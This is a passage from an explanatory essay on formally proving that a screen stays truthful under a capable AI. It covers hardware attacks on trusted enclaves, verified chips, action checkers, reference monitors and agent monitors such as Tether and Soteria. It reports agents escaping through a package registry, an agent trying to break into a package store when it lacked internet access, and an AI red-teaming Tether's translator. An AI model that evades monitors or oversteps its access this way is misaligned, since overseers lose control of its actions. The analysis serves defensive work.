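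In the comments on *Provably Safe AI*, a 2024 list of research projects by Goldhaber and Omohundro, Omohundro called the existing remedies for Rowhammer "fairly hacky" and noted that attackers had found ways around them. He thought a full solution would probably need a formal model of the memory chip's electromagnetic and material physics. With such a model, one could identify every dangerous pattern of memory use and translate programs into equivalent ones that avoid those patterns. But this would lose much of what made a computer the favourable case, because the proof could no longer start from the processor's manual.

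Some chips calculate wrongly. Hochschild and colleagues reported in 2021 that Google was finding a few faulty processor cores in every several thousand machines. The cores gave wrong results only for some operations and raised no alarm. Engineers at Meta traced missing files to a core that computed 1.1<sup>53</sup> as 0, when the answer is about 156. A program had used the result as a file size and treated the file as empty. Such faults break the assumption that the chip computes the same function every time, and they could also make a proof checker accept a false proof. Repeating the check on several machines makes a false acceptance very unlikely. A screen that has to be right at every moment is harder to protect, although random faults would rarely produce a convincing false entry.

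Finally, the chip's circuit may differ from its design. In 2016, Yang and colleagues at the University of Michigan built a processor with one tiny extra component, about the size of a single logic gate. A rare pattern of activity gradually charged this component, which then gave the attacker's program full privileges. Ordinary tests are very unlikely to produce that pattern. This resembles Thompson's compiler attack, but the owner has no equivalent of comparing hashes, because thoroughly inspecting a chip usually destroys it.

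### Forged reports from genuine chips

The attestation designs described earlier kept the signing key in a separate security chip or a small microcontroller. Cloud providers also use protected modes built into the main processor, called trusted execution environments (TEEs). Intel's SGX protects part of a program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines. In each case, the processor encrypts the protected memory and can sign a report of what it has loaded there. TEEs are meant to secure customers' data even from the cloud provider (The Hacker News, 2025).

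In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks on these modes. All three use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot.

| Attack | Memory type | Products affected | Cost of equipment | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | Intel SGX | Up to about $1,000 | The key that signs reports |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under €50 | Access to protected memory, including the ability to alter or replay it |
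| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, Nvidia Confidential Compute | Under $1,000 | The key that signs reports |

Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) puts the cost of the first two attacks at $50 to $1,000. KU Leuven, whose researchers helped develop Battering RAM, puts the cost of that attack at $50. TEE.fail is the most serious of the three because it works on DDR5, the memory in current servers. Hobbyists could build its equipment from second-hand parts.

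*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both Battering RAM and TEE.fail largely to the way the processors encrypt memory. In simplified form:

stored value = E(key, address, data).

While the key stays the same, the same data at the same address is always stored as the same encrypted value. Suppose an address holds either "yes" or "no". An observer on the memory bus can't decrypt either word, but can tell whenever the value changes back to an earlier one. An observer who also knows what the program stored on a few occasions can start a dictionary from encrypted to unencrypted data, which is how Intel describes WireTap.

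Battering RAM instead redirects protected addresses to locations the attacker controls. Intel and AMD had already released software fixes for BadRAM, a related attack from 2024, including a start-up check for such redirection. The new interposer exploits another gap between time of check and time of use, this time in hardware, by behaving normally during the check and redirecting addresses later.

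All three attacks require physical access to the machine. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) reports that TEE.fail also requires control of the operating system's kernel, and then takes three minutes. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, gives the time as about 15 minutes. According to the same post, the researchers forged a TDX report containing nonsensical measurements, and it passed verification at Intel's highest trust level, "UpToDate".

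The makers don't plan to repair the affected chips. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that SEV-SNP isn't meant to resist physical attacks and that AMD will not release mitigations. Intel takes the same view of its products, according to the forum post, and cannot fix the encryption engine with a microcode update. *TEE Anchor* also says that a fix requires new hardware. An earlier version of SGX for consumer processors resisted this kind of attack because its encryption varied with every write.

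Ruling out physical attacks makes sense if the machine is in a well-guarded data centre, where *TEE Anchor* expects more resistance to them. But the customer then has to trust the people guarding it, and avoiding that was a main reason to buy such a processor. Ruling out physical attacks makes even less sense for networks of machines that strangers keep at home. *Intel SGX seems dead for blockchain applications* quotes the WireTap researchers as saying they broke the security of several such networks, including Secret Network and Phala.

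Guards would not have helped against an attack from May 2026. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a way to extract a root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan server processors using software alone. The attack takes control of the small security processor inside the chip, then reads the secret from the chip's permanent storage. The chip derives its report-signing keys from this secret and the version numbers of its firmware. Anyone who has the secret can therefore sign a report that lists the firmware as fully up to date, so installing an update doesn't restore trust in the reports. Milan dates from 2021, and the attack doesn't show that later generations have the same flaws. But it is more worrying for the display guarantee than the interposers are, because an AI can run software but would need a human accomplice or a robot to fit a circuit board to its own server.

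Anyone with a machine's signing key can sign any measurements on any computer, so the owner's phone could show total.py while the machine ran something else or was switched off. A stolen key does not affect a screen wired directly to the machine, because that screen needs no signature. Battering RAM might affect it, because someone who can change memory can change the list itself. A remote owner can reduce the danger by having the phone accept only the key in the owner's machine. An attacker then has to extract that key and cannot use one stolen from another chip.

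### What has been proved about hardware

Chip makers have used formal verification more widely than most software companies, largely because they cannot easily correct a chip they have sold. In 1994, a mathematician found that Intel's Pentium sometimes divided wrongly, and replacing the chips cost the company $475 million. According to a commenter under Goldhaber and Omohundro's list, Intel then gave academic researchers large grants for work on formal methods. Researchers at Cambridge had already published a system for specifying and verifying hardware in 1983, and British defence prototypes soon followed.

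Division is a good case for proof because testing it exhaustively is impractical. There are 2<sup>128</sup> possible pairs of 64-bit numbers, and a machine testing a billion billion pairs a second would need about 11 trillion years to try them all. In a project published in 2023, engineers split the problem into smaller parts, and a computer proved a double-precision division unit correct in 7.5 hours. In 2009, Kaivola and colleagues reported that Intel had used proof instead of its usual coverage-driven tests for the Core i7's execution cluster, which carries out the processor's calculations.

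Proofs exist for entire small processors, such as Silver, whose theorem runs from a CakeML program down to the circuit. Athalye and colleagues at MIT went further in 2024, using their system Parfait to verify small security devices that keep a secret key and sign certificates with it. One of these combined 2,300 lines of software with 13,500 lines of circuit description. The proof shows that it leaks nothing beyond what a 40-line specification allows, even to someone who observes its signals at every clock cycle. It therefore covers timing leaks, which seL4's confidentiality theorem does not. A device like this would be a good place for the key that signs reports to the owner's phone. But the proof concerns the digital circuit, so it would not rule out a leak through power use or an alteration at the factory.

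That device used a processor core called Ibex, which is also part of OpenTitan, an open security chip design developed by Google, the non-profit company lowRISC and others. Anyone can read OpenTitan's circuit description and tests, whereas the designs of most security chips are secret. This makes it easier for reviewers to find design mistakes, but a buyer can't tell from the published design whether the chip in a particular machine matches it.

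Chip makers still simulate their designs extensively, running a software model of the chip on many random and hand-picked inputs and checking the results. One reason is that engineers mostly prove circuits correct with model checkers, which can't handle a whole modern processor because the number of states to examine grows too quickly. The number of states already slowed the checking of APEX. Engineers therefore prove individual blocks correct and use simulation to test whether the blocks work together, for example by starting an operating system on the simulated chip. Simulation can also reveal errors in a specification, which a proof based on that specification would not.

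Supporters of provable hardware think this can be improved. The 7.5-hour proof for the division unit has to be done only once, since later proofs can rely on its result, and engineers could prove many blocks at the same time. A large chip's designers must also have reasons to think the whole chip works. An AI that is good at mathematics might turn those reasons into a proof much shorter than a search through the states. This is plausible for digital logic, but Omohundro himself pointed out that chip companies have concentrated on the correctness of digital circuits, and that there are many other physical routes of attack.

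### Provably compliant hardware

Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend proof to those physical routes. In *Provably safe systems* they propose provably compliant hardware, meaning devices that operate only under a "provable contract". This is a formal condition that secure hardware checks before allowing an action. A graphics processor of this kind might run only proof-carrying code. To stop people from opening the device and bypassing the check, sensors would detect tampering and erase the cryptographic keys inside.

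Under this idea, the owner's server would destroy its signing key before anyone could use an interposer to read it. Manufacturers already sell security modules that erase their keys when someone opens the case, but they show that this works by testing rather than by proof.

A proof would have to specify which attackers it covers. For the most important infrastructure, Omohundro wants security against any agent that obeys the laws of physics, including the most powerful AI. He acknowledged that although engineers have good models of how steel beams bend, an adversary who interferes with the making of the beams can invalidate those models. A proof may be correct at one level of description while an attacker works at a deeper level. Rowhammer attacks, for example, repeatedly access some rows of memory to flip bits in neighboring rows, which the usual model of memory treats as impossible.

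A commenter thought that, even with powerful AI assistance, the programme would need at least a five-to-ten-year effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Omohundro replied that AI would do most of the work if it progressed as fast as some forecasters expected, and that people could meanwhile decide what they wanted it to build. The commenter accepted this for the design work but still worried about replacing so much physical infrastructure. That worry matters less for the display guarantee, because the owner needs only one machine.

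### The bet on an unpickable lock

Goldhaber and Omohundro's list of projects included a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who had declined to co-author a paper on guaranteed-safe AI, welcomed this as a small test of the whole approach. He predicted that nobody would try to make the lock, or that the attempt would fail in design, in manufacture or because someone picked it. He offered to bet up to $10,000 on this, at odds of up to 10 to 1.

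He also offered to bet against another item, a library of machine-learning methods with proven limits on their behaviour, partly because graphics processors may give slightly different results each time they run the same calculation. Omohundro answered that a proof needs only a range that is certain to contain the result. Another commenter objected that for large models such ranges become too wide to be useful. In Omohundro's own example of how ranges widen, *x* lies between 0 and 1, and the simplest method treats the two terms of *x* − *x* as unrelated. It therefore gives a range from −1 to 1, although the answer is always 0. Better methods track how terms are related, but the commenter expected them to become very slow for large models.

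Omohundro declined to bet, saying that he thought the projects should happen, not that they would. His co-author Ben Goldhaber took the bet on the lock, with $1,000 against Hatfield-Dodds's $10,000. They agreed on these terms:

- Hatfield-Dodds wins at the end of 2026 if there is no formally verified design, if the proof does not show that the lock resists mechanical picking, or if there are fewer than three matching physical copies.
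- Goldhaber wins at the end of 2027 if experts have made credible attempts to pick the lock, for example in an open challenge at DEF CON, and failed. If one succeeds, Hatfield-Dodds wins.
- If nobody makes a credible attempt, or it is unclear whether anyone produced the lock, each gives half of their stake to charity.
- The design must allow at least a thousand different keys, and the people trying to pick the lock can study it in advance.

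They left disputes to Raemon, a member of the team that runs LessWrong, who expected to follow a majority vote of that team.

The terms don't define "pick". One commenter asked whether a custom-built device would count if it opened the lock without damage but in a way no locksmith would recognise as picking. Stealing the key from Hatfield-Dodds's pocket with a robot arm presumably would not count. Another commenter wondered about an electronic key that senses pressure and adjusts its own shape. A third argued that finding the right definition is a large part of the verification problem, so the designers should do it and an arbiter should judge the result. This seems right, and the word "program" had the same problem in the case of Roger's screen.

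Whether someone who opens a lock has picked it depends on the definition. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, lists picking as only one of six main ways to defeat a lock. Another is impressioning, which means filing a blank key into shape using the marks the lock leaves on it. Hackaday's *Defeating The [Works By Design]’s Unpickable Lock* (2026) describes a hobbyist who opened a supposedly unpickable lock this way after more than an hour of filing, which doesn't count as picking on the narrow definition. That lock had no formal proof and was not part of the bet. The bet's minimum of a thousand keys is also low enough that someone trying one every ten seconds would get through them all in under three hours.

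Omohundro suggested separating the part of a lock that senses the key from the part that checks it, so that someone working at the keyhole learns nothing about the correct key's shape. He also agreed that any security claim is relative to a stated class of attackers.

At these odds, Goldhaber breaks even if his chance of winning is one in eleven, or about 9 per cent. In April 2025, he wrote that his estimate had fallen below 10 per cent, because he had expected at least one relevant project to start in the previous six months and none had. He did not concede, since he was still unsure how far AI alone might speed things up. In early December 2026 there was no public sign of a formally verified lock, so Hatfield-Dodds will probably win when the year ends. That result would be evidence against the hope that people would quickly take up such projects, but only weak evidence about whether the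 lock is possible, because apparently nobody has tried to build it.

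## Checking each action of the AI instead of the whole machine

Proofs about kernels, compilers and processors are meant to show that a machine has no flaw of a certain kind. In the 2023 exchange, Paul W suggested letting the flaws remain, as long as a component rejected every action by the AI that might exploit one. This component, called an action checker, allows a proposed action only if it can show that the action keeps a stated property true.

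### Two claims about the same machine

Let *s* be the state of the machine, *a* an action by the AI, and step(*s*, *a*) the state that follows. Let Right(*s*) mean that the screen is correct in state *s*. The claim about the whole machine is:

for every state *s* that the machine can reach and every action *a*, Right(step(*s*, *a*)).

The claim about a single action is:

for the current state *s* and the action *a* that the AI has just proposed, Right(step(*s*, *a*)).

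If the claim about the whole machine is true, so is the claim about any single action. Starting total.py on the kernel with the 64-letter slot showed that the claim about a single action can be true when the claim about the whole machine is false.

Checking only the next state is not enough, though, because an action can prepare harm that comes later. Suppose the AI schedules a program to overwrite the kernel's list at midnight. The screen is still correct straight after the scheduling, and at midnight the AI proposes nothing that the checker could refuse. The checker therefore needs a stronger property, Safe, which implies Right and stays true through everything the machine does on its own. The claim to prove is then:

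for every state *s* with Safe(*s*) and every action *a* that the checker approves in *s*, Safe(step(*s*, *a*)).

If the machine starts in a safe state and the AI can act only through the checker, the screen stays correct. But this claim covers every action the checker might approve, so somebody has to prove it in advance, using a model of what the machine does. The proof can ignore the actions that the checker refuses, so it gets no easier if the checker approves everything. If the checker refuses everything, almost no proof is needed, but the AI becomes as useless as Paul W's sponge.

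The checker's task also depends on what counts as one action. "Run this program" is a single command, but its consequences include everything the program does. The checker can analyse the program beforehand, but by Rice's theorem it will then have to refuse some safe programs. Or it can treat each request the program makes to the kernel as a separate action, which makes each check simpler but requires many more checks.

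### A harmless program that the checker refuses

A checker often can't compute the exact result of an action, because it depends on inputs nobody knows yet. With over-approximation, the checker approves the action only if every result the analysis allows for is safe.

The simplest version tracks a range for each number in a program. Suppose a kernel routine copies a process's name into a 64-character slot and fills the rest with spaces so that columns line up on the screen.

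| Step | What the program does | Range that the analysis computes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Set *n* to the length of the requested name | *n* is 0 or more |
| 2 | If *n* is above 64, set *n* to 64 | *n* is 0 to 64 |
| 3 | Copy *n* letters into the slot | The letters end at position 0 to 64 |
| 4 | Set *p* to 64 − *n* | *p* is 0 to 64 |
| 5 | Write *p* spaces after the letters | The spaces end at position 0 to 128 |

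Step 3 passes because the analysis has proved that the letters fit for names of every length. Step 5 fails because position 128 is outside the slot, so the checker rejects the program. The program is actually harmless, since *n* + *p* = 64 and the spaces therefore always end at exactly 64, but the analysis stores a separate range for each number and doesn't record that they add up to 64.

Linux's checker for eBPF extensions makes the same mistake. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives the example of an extension that writes two records into an 800-byte space. If the first takes *u* bytes, the second may take at most 800 − *u*, so they always fit. The Linux checker gives each length a range of 0 to 800, calculates that the second record might end at byte 1,600, and rejects the extension. Even a harmless change by the compiler can make the checker reject a program it previously accepted.

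An analysis that tracks relations between numbers would accept both programs. But it is slower and adds complicated code to the kernel, where a mistake could let a dangerous program through. Even the simpler analysis in Linux lacks a full proof. *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024) reported that nobody had comprehensively investigated whether this analysis's guarantees hold, partly because developers change so much of it in every kernel release.

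### Installing a package on ordinary Linux

Suppose the AI needs a charting tool and asks to install it as a package on an ordinary Linux machine. The command is one line long. The installer then does roughly this:

1. It downloads the package and any others that the package needs, and checks their signatures.
2. It unpacks the files into system directories.
3. It runs the package's set-up scripts with administrator rights. These may add a user account or start a background service.

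Afterwards, the AI runs the new tool. The checker has to show that nothing in this sequence will make the screen wrong.

The signatures identify who approved the package, but the checker must determine what it does. A set-up script with administrator rights could replace the display program or load new code into the kernel. *Caruca* (2025) describes Shseer, a tool that predicts the effects of such scripts. Scripts change files only by running other commands, so Shseer needs a complete description of what each command does to the file system. Caruca can generate these descriptions automatically, but the checker would need them for every command in every script and would also have to analyse the charting tool.

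The installer is also a problem, because it has administrator rights and reads files that the AI may have chosen or written. A malformed package could trigger a flaw in the installer even if the package's scripts look harmless.

Each of these steps also relies on the kernel to open files, write to them and start processes. Formal work on the Linux kernel is at an early stage. *Towards Practical Program Verification for the Linux Kernel* (Nishimura, Lozi and Lawall, 2025) describes work in progress whose case study was a single small function, is_core_idle().

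Now suppose the checker must be sound, meaning that it never approves an unsafe action, but has no proof about the kernel. When a program asks the kernel to open a file, the checker must consider everything the unproved kernel code might do, including overwriting the list of processes, so it must refuse. It must refuse to let the AI list a directory for the same reason. It can approve little more than calculations inside memory that a program already has, and even those depend on the kernel having set up that memory correctly.

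On Linux, proving only the part of the kernel that a particular request uses would still require much of the whole-machine proof, because any part of the kernel can write to any other part's data. The proof for starting total.py would cover only the handling of short names, but it would have to assume that the list was in order beforehand. Justifying that assumption means proving something about all the kernel code that has run since start-up. On seL4, the integrity theorem already establishes which memory a request can change, so the checker would have far less left to prove.

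### Very small probabilities

Roger asked only that an action be "extremely unlikely" to exploit a flaw. Under that standard, a checker might approve familiar requests because they have worked many times before. How low the probability must be depends on the number of actions.

Let *p* be the largest probability of harm that the checker permits for one action, and *N* the number of actions. The union bound, a basic rule of probability, says that the chance of at least one harmful event is at most the sum of the individual chances:

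total risk ≤ *N* × *p*.

To keep the total below 1 per cent over a billion actions, the owner needs:

*p* ≤ 0.01 / 10<sup>9</sup> = 10<sup>−11</sup>.

An agent that takes 5,000 actions a day would need about 550 years to reach a billion actions, but 10,000 such agents together would need 20 days.

The union bound holds however the failures are related. If they are independent, it is nearly exact, and the permitted probability rises only from 1 × 10<sup>−11</sup> to 1.005 × 10<sup>−11</sup>. If they all have one common cause, the bound is much too strict. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the checker's model of the kernel is wrong, and that any such error would make every action harmful. The total risk is then 1 per cent, whether the AI takes one action or a billion. That is already all the risk the owner allows, and a very low bound on the risk of each action can't reduce it if the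 bound assumes the model is right.

Testing cannot establish a probability of 10<sup>−11</sup> either. After *n* independent trials without a failure, the owner can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, so reaching 10<sup>−11</sup> would take about 300 billion trials without a failure. Even then, the result would apply only to actions like the ones tested, and an AI trying to falsify the screen can look for an unusual one.

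*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) presents a probabilistic checker that does not assume failures are independent. In one example, an agent removes sensitive data from a file, merges the result with a second file and sends it to an outsider. The first file is sensitive with probability 0.9, the removal tool fails with probability 0.1, and the second file is sensitive with probability 0.2. If these events were independent, the chance of a leak would be 27.2 per cent. In the worst case it is 30 per cent, because the tool might fail only on sensitive files, and only when the second file is harmless. A checker with a limit of 30 per cent would wrongly allow the transfer if it assumed independence.

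Computing the exact worst case takes exponentially long, so they used a faster method that never underestimates it. On two sets of agent tasks, it took 0.2 and 0.3 seconds on average. These tests compared the method with the exact calculation on small cases with mostly invented probabilities, so they show that the mathematics works but not how often real leaks would occur. The method also assumes that attackers cannot affect how often the tools fail. Over very long runs, such as a billion actions, with many merged files, the upper bound can rise to 100 per cent even if every starting probability is tiny.

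### Fifty false refusals a day

A checker can always reduce the risk by refusing more actions. If it wrongly refuses 1 per cent of harmless actions, an agent that takes 5,000 actions a day will face 50 false refusals, or about one every half hour. If the refusals are independent, a job of 200 actions has only a 13 per cent chance of finishing without a false refusal.

The owner could review each refusal, but at three minutes each, that would take two and a half hours a day for one agent. If one action in a million is a real attack, the owner will see about 10,000 false alarms for each attack, and will probably start approving everything long before the first attack. Solko-Breslin and colleagues call this approval fatigue.

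Developers can also weaken the check itself. *Kernel extension verification is untenable* (2023) describes a worrying trend in Linux. The checker's limits made useful eBPF extensions too hard to write, so developers added ways for extensions to call unsafe kernel functions. This made the extensions more capable, but the safety guarantee did not cover those functions.

Checking each action is hard partly because the monitor has to decide at once. *Kairos* (2026) argues that a monitor that can only allow or refuse will err either by stopping legitimate work or by releasing attacks. It proposes holding an action's effects in a staging area and deciding later, when more is known. This would help with an email that can wait an hour, but less with a package that the AI needs for its next step.

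### Training the AI to be easy to check

Paul W proposed penalising false refusals in training, so that the AI would learn to choose actions that the checker can approve. These actions can work just as well as the ones the checker refuses. For example, the checker refuses the padding routine because of how the routine computes where to stop. A programmer could replace steps 4 and 5 with "for each position from *n* + 1 to 64, write a space". The result is identical, but the range for the position is now 1 to 64, so the checker accepts it. An AI could learn to make many changes like this.

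Other actions have no version that is easy to check. However the AI phrases its request for the charting package, the set-up scripts still run as administrator on an unproved kernel. The AI could instead write its own charting code, which takes longer and may work less well, or it could produce no charts. If the penalty for refused actions is too large, the AI scores better by doing nothing. Suppose a job is worth 10 points and takes 200 actions, and the checker refuses 1 per cent of them. With a penalty of 6 points per refusal, the AI can expect to lose 12 points for two refusals, so working earns −2 points on average, while doing nothing earns 0.

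Training also makes mistakes in the checker more dangerous. A sound checker passes only safe actions, so the AI can't get an unsafe one through by searching for actions that pass. But if the checker passes some unsafe actions, the penalty for refusals trains the AI to find them whenever they are an easier way to finish the job.

An AI can also learn from refusals without retraining. In *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes a plan for a task and an automatic verifier checks it for rule violations. The model then has up to eight attempts to repair the plan. With a library of ready-made steps, 65 of 68 plans passed, nearly half of them at the first attempt. Without the library, 38 of 60 passed. This is encouraging for Paul W's idea, but the tasks were things like cancelling airline reservations, which involve much simpler rules and possible actions than an operating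 system does.

### The reference monitor

In 1972, a report by James Anderson for the US Air Force described the reference monitor, a component that decides on every attempt to use a protected resource. It has to meet three requirements:

- Every attempt must go through it, with no way round.
- Nobody it controls may be able to alter it.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse completely.

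An action checker has to meet the same requirements. The first, that the agent can't go around the checker, was not met in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped through a package registry. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) tries to meet it for cloud systems by making every service reject changes that don't carry the checker's own credentials, which the agent doesn't have.

Many commercial agents don't have a reference monitor in this sense. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) examined 14 policy layers in products and found that 5 relied on the language model to obey written instructions. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) explains that this is weak because the instruction reaches the model in the same stream of text as the data it is meant to control, so the data can override it. Using a second model as the monitor only partly helps, since that model also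 reads text the agent can influence.

*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) proves that the actions that a monitor lets through satisfy a formal contract. Because the monitor is outside the model, the proof assumes nothing about how the AI behaves, but it does assume that the monitor intercepts every effect and identifies each one correctly. On ordinary Linux, both assumptions depend on the kernel, and so does the requirement that nobody can alter the monitor.

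### Letting the AI supply the proof

A checker is easier to keep small if it doesn't have to find the proofs. Proof-carrying code, which George Necula proposed in 1997, leaves that work to the program's supplier. The supplier may need a long search to find a proof, but the recipient only has to check each step, and an invalid proof fails the check.

Recent work applies this to the eBPF extension with two records. When the Linux checker gets stuck, it writes down what would have to be true for the extension to be unsafe:

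0 ≤ *u* ≤ 800 and *u* + (800 − *u*) > 800.

A solver outside the kernel then looks for a proof that this is impossible. For this example, the proof has 33 steps and takes up 852 bytes. A small proof checker inside the kernel checks the proof, and the kernel accepts the extension if the proof is valid. According to Cai and colleagues, such systems have admitted thousands of safe extensions that Linux used to reject.

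The proof checker then has to be correct. Cai and colleagues examined one of about 5,000 lines and found 13 bugs, including proof steps that it accepted without checking. They showed that an attacker could use a forged proof to get an unsafe extension into the kernel. Their replacement, Keel, has a machine-checked proof of its own. In a test on 1,891 proofs, it accepted every one that the old checker accepted, plus 16 valid ones that the old checker rejected. Inside the kernel, it ran 1.3 times as fast as the old one. This is the clearest evidence that checking can be rigorous and fast. But the evidence covers only small extensions, and users still have to trust the C compiler and the part of Linux that writes down the condition.

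Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, extend the idea from programs to an agent's individual actions. Each tool comes with a model that lists the possible outcomes of using it. Before the agent can use the tool, it has to prove that:

- the model allows at least one outcome from the current state;
- every outcome that the model allows, including intermediate states, satisfies the contract.

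Without the first condition, the statement about "every outcome" would be automatically true if the model allowed no outcomes. Because the agent sees only part of the state, its proof has to cover every state that fits what it sees. In their example, an agent arranges a trip with a budget of €2,000. After a €900 booking, it could not prove that another for €1,200 would stay within the budget, so the second booking would not go through.

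This is almost exactly the (state, action) guarantee that Roger described, and Ciliberto and colleagues prove that it holds for any agent, including a malicious one. The contract for the display guarantee could require every entry in the list to have the right hash. But the parties have to trust the tools' models. For the charting package, the model would have to describe the installer and the kernel accurately, and nobody has such a model for Linux.

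*Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) also adapts Necula's idea, but its guardrail approves an action when a solver finds a way for it to be consistent with the safety rules. This is enough if the action can have only one outcome, but if it can have several, the solver may find a safe one even though others break the rules.

### Capabilities and sandboxes

With capabilities, the unforgeable tokens that seL4 uses, a checker only has to determine what a program can do, not predict what it will do. Suppose the charting package gets one token for reading the data file and another for writing to a private folder. Whatever its scripts contain, they can only affect that folder. The checker can therefore approve the installation by examining the two tokens, without analysing the package's code.

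This is a very coarse over-approximation, since it assumes that the package will use its rights in the worst possible way. Many packages would also have to change, because their set-up scripts expect administrator rights. Tokens also don't prevent an agent from misusing rights it needs. For example, an agent that is allowed to read private files and send email can email private files. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) provides machine-checked definitions for such cases, modelling an agent and a capability monitor as one system.

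A sandbox can impose similar limits on machine code. In one method, every instruction that writes to memory must follow one that forces the address into the program's own region, for example by keeping only the last 16 bits. The checker scans the code once for this pattern, so the check doesn't depend on the program's purpose. In 2012, Morrisett and colleagues published RockSalt, a checker for a browser sandbox of this kind, with a machine-checked proof based on a model of the processor's instructions.

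Restricted programming languages move the check into the compiler. *Rex* replaces the eBPF checker by requiring programmers to write kernel extensions in the safe part of Rust, a language whose rules exclude many memory errors. A small runtime component handles problems the compiler can't rule out, such as an extension that runs too long. Programmers have their code rejected for puzzling reasons less often, but the Rust compiler becomes part of the trusted computing base.

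With all these methods, a confined program still has to request files, network access and screen space from the system outside it. An ordinary Linux program can make hundreds of kinds of request, but an owner who permits only ten needs proofs about just ten parts of that system.

### Agents under formal policies in 2026

Researchers have built many action checkers for AI agents since 2025, and most enforce a policy about data or business rules. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that formal enforcement needs a policy with an exact meaning and usually a fixed list of possible actions. "Do not share sensitive data" has no exact meaning, and an agent that can write programs has no fixed list of actions. The display guarantee is easier to define exactly, because whether a hash is correct doesn't depend on context.

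Language models increasingly write the policies. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) translates written instructions into formal rules, and on a medical benchmark these covered substantially more of the instructions than earlier hand-written rules. In *ActGov* (2026), a model proposes rules, and a solver has to show that they preserve fixed security properties before an administrator can activate them. The solver runs in advance, so it doesn't slow the agent down. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) supports rules about where data came from, even if the data passed through several agents. *Agenra* (2026) makes each decision in a core written and partly verified in Lean, but users still have to trust the surrounding Python code, the tool descriptions and any human reviewers.

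He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks with four language models. Soteria checks the plan and then every action, because models don't always follow their plans. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.4-mini broke the rules 12 times with verified plans but no monitor. With the monitor, there were no violations in any test. The table shows the results for the strongest model, Claude Opus 4.6.

| Tasks | Finished without Soteria | Finished without Soteria and without a violation | Finished with Soteria | Cost per task, without and with Soteria |
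|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 airline tasks | 64.0% | 52.0% | 88.0% | $0.32, $0.80 |
| 114 retail tasks | 53.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% | $0.37, $0.64 |
| 43 terminal, file and document tasks | 30.2% | 11.6% | 18.6% | $0.97, $0.43 |

In the airline and retail tests, the checked agent surprisingly finished more work than the unchecked one, probably because the plan helped the model find the right steps. The last row is closer to the owner's machine and less encouraging, because there the checked agent finished fewer tasks than the unchecked one, unless one excludes tasks that involved a violation. The absence of violations is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers counted violations of the same rules that the monitor enforced. They wrote between 24 and 41 rules for each set of tasks, which took a few hours per set, and corrected some after looking at the results.

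*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) addresses the harder case of an agent that can run any Linux command. Tether first runs each command on a disposable copy of the file system, holds back its network traffic and records its requests to the kernel. It translates these requests into 11 simple actions, such as "read", "copy" and "upload", and checks them against a policy written in Lean. It applies the changes to the real system only if they pass. It also tracks sensitive data between commands. For example, an agent may upload a harmless report, but if it then copies a confidential file over the report, Tether blocks the same upload command.

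The researchers replayed recorded agent runs from two benchmarks, leaving out runs that Tether could not fully trace or model. They compared Tether with Auto Mode, a monitor that uses a language model to judge commands in the coding tool Claude Code.

| Monitor | Attacks stopped, out of 344 | Harmless runs refused, out of 1,590 |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 (100%) | 74 (4.7%) |
| Auto Mode with its usual rules | 315 (91.6%) | 155 (9.7%) |
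| Auto Mode with Tether's policy | 307 (89.2%) | 55 (3.5%) |

Stopping all 344 attacks is a strong result, but by the 3/*n* rule it shows only that the miss rate for similar attacks is probably below about 0.9 per cent, a bound far above 10<sup>−11</sup>. The rate of false refusals may also be higher outside the benchmark, because the researchers refined the policy on benchmark runs. They give no figure for the delay, but say the tool that records requests slowed their experiments considerably.

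Tether's mistakes follow the same pattern as the padding routine and the charting package. Of the 74 refusals, 17 came from commands such as a search through all files, which opens secret files even if the agent never uses their contents. Another 50 came from unrequested changes to protected system files, some made by package installations.

Many of the excluded runs used databases or background processes, which Tether can block but not yet follow in detail. In others, the attack maliciously changed a file that the agent was allowed to edit. By the researchers' count, checking 28 per cent of runs in one benchmark and 22 per cent in the other would require judging content, which no formal monitor can do.

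Tether's policy has machine-checked proofs, but the part that translates kernel requests into simple actions does not. The researchers tested that part with random cases and with an AI told to get around it. The AI's success rate fell from 40 per cent to zero over three rounds of repairs. One early gap involved hard links, which give a file a second name. Tether also relies on the Linux kernel to report requests correctly and keep the disposable copy separate, and the researchers exclude attacks on the kernel. If the AI started a process with an 80-letter name on a kernel with the 64-letter slot, Tether would record an ordinary request to start a program, but the trial run would already have damaged the list.

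## The argument that useful work puts the guarantee out of reach

Roger predicted that nobody would soon guarantee a truthful screen by formally checking the actions of an AI that does useful work, but he gave only part of his reasoning. A fuller argument for the prediction has five premises:

1. Useful work needs large software that changes quickly.
2. Such software contains flaws that an attacker can exploit.
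3. Capable AI can find those flaws.
4. Without a proof that an action is harmless, the owner must refuse it or accept the risk.
5. Replacing the software with proved software costs more than competing developers will bear.

If all five are true, an owner who wants an AI that can compete with other people's has to do without the guarantee.

### The size of the software

Developers give AI agents a lot of software. In the research environment described in OpenAI's technical report on the July incident, an agent could have a command line, Python, a web browser and a way to install packages. Taking tools away makes some jobs impossible. In May 2026, one of OpenAI's agents had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, but it had no internet access. It spent a long time looking for a way to get access, and tried to break into the package store.

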